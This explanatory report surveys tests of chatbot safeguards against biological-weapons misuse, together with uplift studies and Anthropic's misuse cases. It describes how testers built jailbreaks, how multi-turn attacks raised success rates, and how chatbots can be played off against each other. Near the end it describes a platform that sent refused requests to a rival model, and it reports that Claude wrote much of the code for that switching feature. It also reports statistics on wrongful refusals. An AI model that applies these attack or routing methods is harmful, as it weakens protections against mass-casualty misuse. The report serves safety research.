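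Anthropic's 30 hours also isn't comparable to the six hours the institute needed against GPT-5.5. The institute's expert team was attacking safeguards against hacking, while Anthropic's bounty hunters were working on weapons questions with a different standard for success.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's false-alarm rates are not directly comparable because they are shares of different sets of questions. OpenAI tests its models on harmless questions about advanced biology, and GPT-6 Astra refused 2.2% of them with the other safeguards off. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic to Sonnet 4.5, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology. If biology made up 1% of that traffic and accounted for every false alarm, the classifiers would have wrongly blocked 5% of biology questions.

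When a Fable 5 request is blocked, the user may still get a good answer from Opus as a fallback, whereas OpenAI's blocks usually leave the user without an answer. Counting the fallback answer as a refusal makes Claude look less useful than it is, while counting it as Fable 5's answer means grading the wrong model.

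## How ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok compare in outside tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own test questions, so their results can't show which company's chatbot is better protected, and they don't cover Google or xAI. There is no agreed way to compare biological safeguards between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared tests, along with how often their models wrongly refuse harmless questions.

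Several outside groups have put the same questions to different companies' models. Claude and ChatGPT mostly resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini and Grok. But in the comparison that showed the widest gap overall, the difference in biology was much smaller than the headline suggested.

### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to jailbreak four leading models in the summer of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000.

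For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The attacks covered five subjects: biology, chemistry, explosives, hacking, and radiological and nuclear weapons.

Each subject had 72 prohibited requests. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight of them and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 requests, then tried the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

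About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and about 2% were for Gemini. Of the red-teamer's attacks, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The headline prices are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attacks an attacker would have to try and the number of attempts needed to check each attack. If an attempt costs 10 cents, one attack in 50 works and checking an attack takes 20 attempts on average, the first jailbreak costs $100. They raised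 the estimate when the successful attacks were near-copies of each other, because several versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than several unrelated tricks.

Cost estimates depend heavily on the method used. A hacking jailbreak for Grok cost $24 on average, but an attacker looking for a first one would spend an estimated $206. By the second method, Gemini cost more than $300 to jailbreak in every subject. Grok was still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

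Both methods count only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account, so the prices are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The $14,000 figure for Claude and ChatGPT is a statistical minimum, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak for either model from which to calculate an actual price. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average. The minimum was the same $14,200 for both models, so it mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't show which of the two is stronger.

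It also applies only to fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against well-defended models. The UK institute's testers, who could adapt their attacks, broke GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards within hours.

### The exception for biology

FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. But FAR.AI claimed in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". If those domains included biology, the attack can't have met FAR.AI's own standard for a universal jailbreak in biology.

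The most likely reason is that Google and xAI had aimed most of their filtering at biology. Timm and colleagues also sent the prohibited requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the system blocked before the model wrote anything. The table shows those rates, averaged over FAR.AI's two sets of requests, alongside the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak.

| Subject | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
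|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Chemistry | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Hacking | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Grok's partial filter blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests but seems to have achieved little, since chemistry was still the subject in which Grok was cheapest to break. Claude Fable 5 blocked every request in all five subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most requests about biology and hacking but very few about chemistry. It still withstood every chemistry attack, so its protection there must have come mainly from the model's own refusals or from later checks.

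Grok's protection in biology was recent. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

Finding no jailbreak that met the standard is weaker evidence in biology than in hacking. FAR.AI used an AI model to judge whether each answer counted as a success, then had people check a sample. They found that the AI judge had missed 20 of 60 successes in biology, compared with 5 of 44 in hacking. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% standard. The problem is probably smaller than this, because the judge is more likely to miss vague answers than detailed ones, and ten jailbreaks did reach the standard on Grok 4.3.

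FAR.AI also didn't test the models on harmless questions. This matters for Claude Fable 5 because its filters still blocked almost all biology questions in mid-July. Those broad filters can't fully explain Anthropic's good result, though, because Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the same attacks without them.

With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the listed public techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. FAR.AI recommends filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activity, all of which some developers already use. FAR.AI acknowledges that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, because the list leaves out the strongest attacks. Failing is more informative, because it means the company hasn't stopped attacks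 that its competitors can stop.

### Cisco's 88%

Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Constantin (2026) relayed in July in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The headline also included attack success rates of up to 88%, a figure that appears to come from a different exercise rather than from attempts to get help with biological weapons.

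Cisco had published the same figure two months earlier. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from five companies, and the 88% is for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Grok wasn't among the three chatbots in the biology demonstration. Conley and Chang's test covered many kinds of unwanted content, including hate speech and profanity, and they gave no separate rate for biology. Such a rate would have meant little, because they used only about five attacks per model in most categories.

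They also tested the models without the content filters and other protections that a finished product may have, so their results mainly show how well the models themselves resisted. The results reveal little about a filter like Google's, which covers almost nothing but biology.

The study is more useful for understanding persistent attacks. Conley and Chang compared single prompts with attacks in which the attacker could reply to the model over several turns.

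| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks over several turns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failure rate, so a customer who knows only that a product runs on Grok can't tell which rate applies.

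### Tests without a jailbreak

SecureBio's BioTIER test checks how a model responds to direct requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe 542 prompts written by 15 experts. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous information, which they think a model should withhold from almost everyone. Another 149 concern research that verified scientists, but not the general public, should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to a dangerous subject.

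SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models. Of the prompts that a model should refuse when they come from a member of the public, the most permissive model refused fewer than 10% and the most cautious refused almost all. The models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Many answered every one, and the worst answered 75%. Most of the wrong refusals were of questions close to the line between harmless and harmful, so the cautious models were generally misjudging difficult cases rather than refusing biology questions in general.

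A low combined score on BioTIER can mean that a model answers the most dangerous requests, or that its developer disagrees with SecureBio about what ordinary users should be allowed to know. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 about restricted research would score only 63%, though its developer may have intended that result.

In April, The New York Times cited a report in which Google's latest model did worse than its rivals. That finding is harder to assess because the newspaper didn't name the report or describe its method. It may also soon have become outdated, given the block that Google added outside Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI probably encountered in July.

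Grok has done well in some of these tests. In *RefusalBench*, which compares how models handle questions about biological research, Grok 4.20 was the best at telling levels of risk apart, although it ranked seventh in how often it refused. It scored 0.787 on Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. For example, a model that refused 85% of the risky prompts and 6% of the harmless ones would score 0.79. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Half of the 18 models tended to add warnings to an answer but still partly help, which a simple refusal count misses.

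*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates across the 16 combinations of model and software ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, later ran the test on Grok 4.6, which got the best overall score of any model the company had tried.

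These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because a model can be good at recognising a dangerous request in ordinary language and still be jailbroken. The two groups also tested different versions of Grok. FAR.AI used Grok 4.5, and LatchBio used an updated version of its successor.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 measured safeguards by how long the institute's experts took to defeat them. It compared two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, a 40-fold improvement.

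The improvement is real, but the evidence for it comes from only two attacks. The older model had a publicly known weakness, while the newer one required a new attack. If the first company had fixed that weakness before the test, the ratio might have been much smaller. The two attacks also had similar results, with the older model complying with 98% of requests and the newer one with 89%. Seven hours is less than one working day, although the institute expected a beginner to need far longer.

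The institute also found that, of two recent models from different companies, one took about ten times as long to jailbreak on biology as the other. On another model, experts needed five hours for biology but only 10 minutes for a different subject, which fits the pattern FAR.AI later found in Gemini and Grok. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public hacking competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them.

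It also reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, whereas FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests' designs may partly explain why the results differ.

| Test | Requests | Attacker | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, 2026 | Biology, chemistry, explosives, hacking, radiological and nuclear | Software and one expert, using fixed attacks | An attack that worked on at least 75% of a subject's requests |
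| Cisco, 2026 | Many kinds of unwanted content | Attackers who adapted over several turns | Each attack that achieved its aim |
| BioTIER, 2026 | Biology, both risky and harmless | None | Refusing risky prompts and answering harmless ones |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Mainly biological misuse | Experts who developed attacks for each model | Time needed to find a universal jailbreak |

The institute's experts could keep changing an attack until it worked, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI's results therefore show which models are vulnerable to low-effort, public methods, and the institute's show whether any model could withstand a determined specialist. Claude Fable 5 could pass FAR.AI's test and fail the institute's.

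How each group counts success matters just as much. If an attack gets answers to 60% of a model's prohibited requests, FAR.AI would record no universal jailbreak, but a count of individual successes like Cisco's would give a failure rate of 60%. An attacker who needed help with many steps would find that attack very useful.

The groups also differed in how they checked the answers. The institute found that its jailbreaks produced information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant but did not assess whether they were correct, so some of the successful jailbreaks of Gemini and Grok may have produced confident but wrong answers. Timm and colleagues doubt that this would change the ranking, citing research in which the most capable models lost little accuracy when jailbroken.

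### How Google and xAI responded

Google assesses its models under its Frontier Safety Framework. It rated both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Marshall and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro did reach a lower alert threshold, and Google added precautionary safeguards to both models. OpenAI and Anthropic treated their leading models of the same period as having reached the level that requires strong biological safeguards. It is unclear from the ratings alone whether Gemini was less capable or Google set its critical level higher.

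Gemini's filter blocked 99% of FAR.AI's plain biology requests, which gives some independent support to Google's assurance in April about its newest models. But FAR.AI's results also show that the repair was narrow, because almost no filter applied to questions about nerve agents or explosives. The only other protection was the model's own refusals, which FAR.AI could defeat for a few hundred dollars.

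FAR.AI sent the companies an uncensored version of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither the published report nor the announcement includes a reply from Google or xAI. xAI also did not respond to Inc. magazine's questions in the spring, but it seems to have been working on the problem. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, and LatchBio described the latest version of Grok 4.6 as a significant improvement on the versions it had tested earlier.

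### The weakest available model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest capable models, because someone whom Claude refuses can switch to another chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic could spend another year improving its classifiers and make an attack only slightly harder.

An attacker can also combine several chatbots. If four chatbots each refused 90% of prohibited questions, and their mistakes were independent, someone who put every question to all four would get at least one answer to about 34% of them. Marshall and colleagues call this tactic "safeguard arbitrage" and want developers to agree on a common minimum, so that every chatbot refuses the same dangerous questions. This would help most if the companies also stopped the same attacks, since an attacker needs a jailbreak that works on only one of the four.

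The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. Without a jailbreak, even the most cautious open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the risky prompts. SecureBio estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in ability, while the institute had estimated four to eight months.

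FAR.AI's testers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to draft many of the prohibited requests. They also used its answers to build the lists of harmful content that they looked for in the other models' replies. The test, which Claude and ChatGPT passed, therefore largely measured whether models would provide the kind of information DeepSeek had already provided.

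Strong safeguards on the best models still have some value. An attacker who has to use a weaker model gets worse help, and the difference may matter most in the difficult parts of a project, where an older model is more likely to make a mistake that a beginner can't spot. An attacker who moves between companies also gives each of them a chance to notice suspicious activity. The institute's main argument for safeguards is that they give governments time to strengthen other defences. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies have today will eventually be widely available. Good safeguards can delay that. But if the open-weight models are only four months behind, governments don't have much time.

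One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) described research on this approach by Stella Biderman and colleagues. It would suit open-weight models particularly well, because an attacker who strips out a model's refusals gains little if the model has no dangerous knowledge.

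The institute wrote in December 2025 that early evidence suggested filtering training data could prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but that it was unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice. Developers would have to decide which biology to remove, and the BioTIER results suggest that even good systems make mistakes near the boundary between harmful and harmless biology. An attacker who had the missing papers could also train the model on them or include them in the prompt. Filtering would not affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

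## Whether a chatbot's instructions help someone make a biological weapon

How much a safeguard failure matters depends on uplift, which is how much the chatbot helps someone succeed. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with a chatbot and one with only the internet, and comparing their success rates. The same result can sound large or small depending on how they express it. If 5% of the internet group and 17% of the chatbot group succeed, the gain is 12 percentage points, and the chatbot group's success rate is 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio, which is the chatbot group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) divided by the internet group's, is about 3.9.

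The evidence gets less alarming as studies get closer to real laboratory work. Chatbots answer written questions about experiments better than experts do, and they help novices a great deal with written tasks. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, they made little difference to whether novices could complete the whole job.

### Questions about laboratory work

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. In early 2025, o3, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test's questions in their own specialties, according to an article from the AI research organisation METR (2026).

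The test has 322 questions. Each describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a photograph, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed about one time in 16. The experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

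Newer models have outscored every expert SecureBio had tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to do so, and GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026 with a score of 52%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts GPT-5.6 Sol above every expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. Sol scored 68% on the one covering knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have.

OpenAI has also tried to test practical know-how that isn't available online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures from their own laboratories, introduced mistakes and asked models what had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, while a strong expert would score about 36%. On another set of 60 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% against an expert baseline of 80%, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. Counting refusals this way had raised GPT-5.4's score on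 the same questions from 65% to 83.8%.

The AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in December 2025. Every frontier model it tested was better than experts at troubleshooting experiments, and the best scored almost 90% higher. Models had also begun to beat experts at some questions that included photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish. This could help a novice who can see that an experiment looks wrong but doesn't know the words to describe it.

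The person who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory has to do both and then carry out the advice. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its decision to rate the models as High.

### Novices with a written task

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

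Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The gains varied widely by task.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
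| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on high-concern human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Remarkably, philosophy and English graduates with a chatbot could outscore virologists, though the results on written questions come from only ten people. The row for the long design problem may be the most informative, because AI didn't help there. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of using AI. If they are right, much of a chatbot's value to a novice comes from finding the right source. But the evidence for that is weak, because some models refused to help with this task and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

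The novices were also bad at judging whether their answers were right. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer loses one mark on a written test but could waste weeks in a laboratory. On many of the tests, the AI models did better alone than when novices used them.

In the study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication in their written responses that they had difficulty getting dual-use information, which is weaker evidence than if they had said it was easy. Most of them also used models from before companies added their strictest biological filters. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model with the blocking classifiers. Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions when SecureBio later gave it the same test on human pathogens. The participants' experience therefore provides little evidence about the filters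 on today's best-protected chatbots.

Writing a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to what an attacker would need. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It didn't publish the number of participants or either group's success rate, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, but only about 4.5% if 1% had.

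The institute scores protocols out of ten for feasibility, and a protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component. It has had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Laboratory tests are better evidence than a grader's opinion alone, but they don't show that the non-experts could have followed the protocols themselves.

Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed, and others had only the internet. Biodefence experts gave the Claude users much higher scores and found far fewer critical failures in their plans. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, so the newer models were probably more useful.

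The comparison group also affects the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compared novices who used its Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing rival. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger one more model adds, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond a web search. Reflection described the trial as small and not statistically significant. It also said such paper exercises leave out several factors, including laboratory skill, access to materials and whether the plan would work.

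### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether the gains on paper carry over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

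Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resembled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory technique. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers switched off.

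The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The difference was not statistically significant.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but that count overstates the evidence because someone who completes an early step is more likely to reach the later ones.

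After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

Small gains on each step could produce a large gain overall. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing it is about 3%. Raising each step to 60% would raise the total to nearly 8%. But if AI helps with four steps and leaves the fifth at 5%, the chance of completing the project can't exceed 5%. Something like this may have happened in the trial. Many people learned to grow cells, but few got through the harder tasks. In the assembly task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but wasn't much more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models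 often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish.

Outsiders also overestimated how well participants would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. The forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. One of the trial's authors wrote for METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

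The AI companies had a stake in the outcome. The study was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design. But it would have been hard for a sponsor to bias the result, because the team had registered its main measure in advance and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

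The AI Security Institute's findings are more worrying. In its internal studies, novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavy use and success at growing cells. The tasks may have differed, or the institute's heavier users may have been more persistent. The institute gives no success rate for people without AI, so its result doesn't contradict the trial's.

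### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, or an unwritten habit that everyone in a laboratory has learned. People who doubt that chatbots are dangerous often argue that making a biological weapon depends on this kind of skill, so even perfect instructions would do little to help a beginner, just as a perfect book on surgery would do little to help a beginner operate.

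Past attacks give the argument some support. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill. It was determined to kill, and two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. By contrast, the US Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters had spent decades working with anthrax.

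Two cases are weak evidence, and the first doesn't fit the argument neatly. Scientists later identified the cult's bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines, which is essentially harmless to people. The cult therefore failed at least partly because it lacked factual knowledge, which chatbots supply. The 2001 case is not certain, because a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Even if the FBI was right that a specialist was responsible, one specialist's success doesn't prove that only specialists can succeed.

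In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They identify what made such projects succeed and argue that a chatbot can put it into words. They questioned three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that AI models can already guide a motivated person to make a biological weapon.

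The Norwegian case shows that a determined person working alone can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. But he did it in 2011, without a chatbot, so the case is better evidence against tacit knowledge as a barrier than it is evidence that chatbots help people do such work. It also concerns chemistry, and working with living material may leave less room for error. Brent and McKelvey judged the instructions in the poliovirus conversations accurate, but whether a novice could carry them out is disputed.

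Laboratory evidence supports both sides. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures. Claude gave no measurable advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People can evidently learn a good deal of supposedly tacit skill from videos.

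But that finding also weakens the case that the chatbot makes the difference. If demonstrations teach hand skills better than text does, the relevant help was already free online. The chatbots' errors in the DNA task were also factual, and better models could correct them without teaching anyone hand skills.

### Newer models and trained users

The Active Site trial is already old by AI standards. Four leading models came out while it was running, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last part. Models have since got better at the written tests, and AI agents can now carry out several steps of a design task themselves. If a newer model gave the right DNA sequences, one of the main obstacles participants faced would shrink.

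Better test scores don't necessarily mean better results in the laboratory. The models in the trial already beat most experts on written virology questions, yet they gave participants little help. A stronger reason to expect AI to help more in future is that people may be learning to use it better. Four in ten people in the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have given the model more information than a description. The trial's co-author at METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the effect of AI in the real world, and proposes running new ones about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

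Trained people may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI could also help experts work in a neighbouring discipline where they lack knowledge. SecureBio's scientists thought GPT-5.5's cautious, general answers probably gave novices little help but might show an experienced person which research obstacles to tackle. They reported "meaningful expert uplift" with GPT-5.6 Sol, but said the model's weak judgement still made human input necessary.

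AI agents could widen the gap. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use them to test and improve far more biological designs than before.

A small relative gain for an expert can be more dangerous than a large one for a beginner. Suppose a beginner who attempts an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a trained biologist has a 1 in 20 chance. A chatbot that quadrupled the beginner's chance would add 3 in 10,000, while one that raised the biologist's chance by a fifth would add 100 in 10,000. More than 30 beginners would have to try to match the danger added by one biologist. But there are far more beginners than biologists, and nobody knows how many people in either group would try.

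Most of the evidence on experts comes from conversations, written tasks and the judgement of the people who ran them. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts like the one Active Site ran with novices. METR explains that such a trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

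### The anthrax instructions

None of these studies evaluated the instructions that the institute's testers got from the unnamed chatbot in May 2026. The New York Times did not publish them, so readers can't compare them with what a web search would give. In its 2025 report, the institute warned that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

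The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that the instructions alone would have enabled a beginner to carry out an attack. Its participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each, and had a professional laboratory with the materials in stock, but 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the core tasks. Someone at home with one set of instructions would have much less help, though they could ask for more if a jailbreak kept working.

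But the trial used older models and was about viruses. Working with anthrax bacteria takes partly different skills, so the trial's 5.2% doesn't directly measure anyone's chance of making an anthrax weapon. The trial also didn't include a trained microbiologist, who would need less teaching and might benefit from a single correct answer.

The institute could reduce this uncertainty without publishing any of the instructions. It already scores protocols for feasibility and has checked some of its scores in a laboratory. Specialists could grade the chatbot's instructions and the best ones novices assembled from the internet, without knowing which were which. Publishing only the two scores would show how much better the chatbot's instructions were, but not whether a novice could carry them out.

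## What real use shows: attempted misuse and scientists refused

In the uplift studies, volunteers did tasks set by researchers. Evidence about people pursuing their own biological projects comes mostly from the AI companies, which can see the conversations. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons work. It believed no private company had released such evidence before.

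Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. All five biology cases involved working scientists, although Anthropic had built its classifiers mainly to stop beginners. The company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

### Anthropic's five cases

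In May 2026 Claude's biology classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can help vaccine developers as well as weapon makers. Anthropic still investigated further, partly because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute.

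The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developers knew the classifiers bothered these customers, so they built a feature that automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Marshall and colleagues had warned that attackers might switch between chatbots in this way.

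The classifier had stopped the original application, and Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. But the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the switching feature, because the developer had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, which now emphasised the functions the virus had lost.

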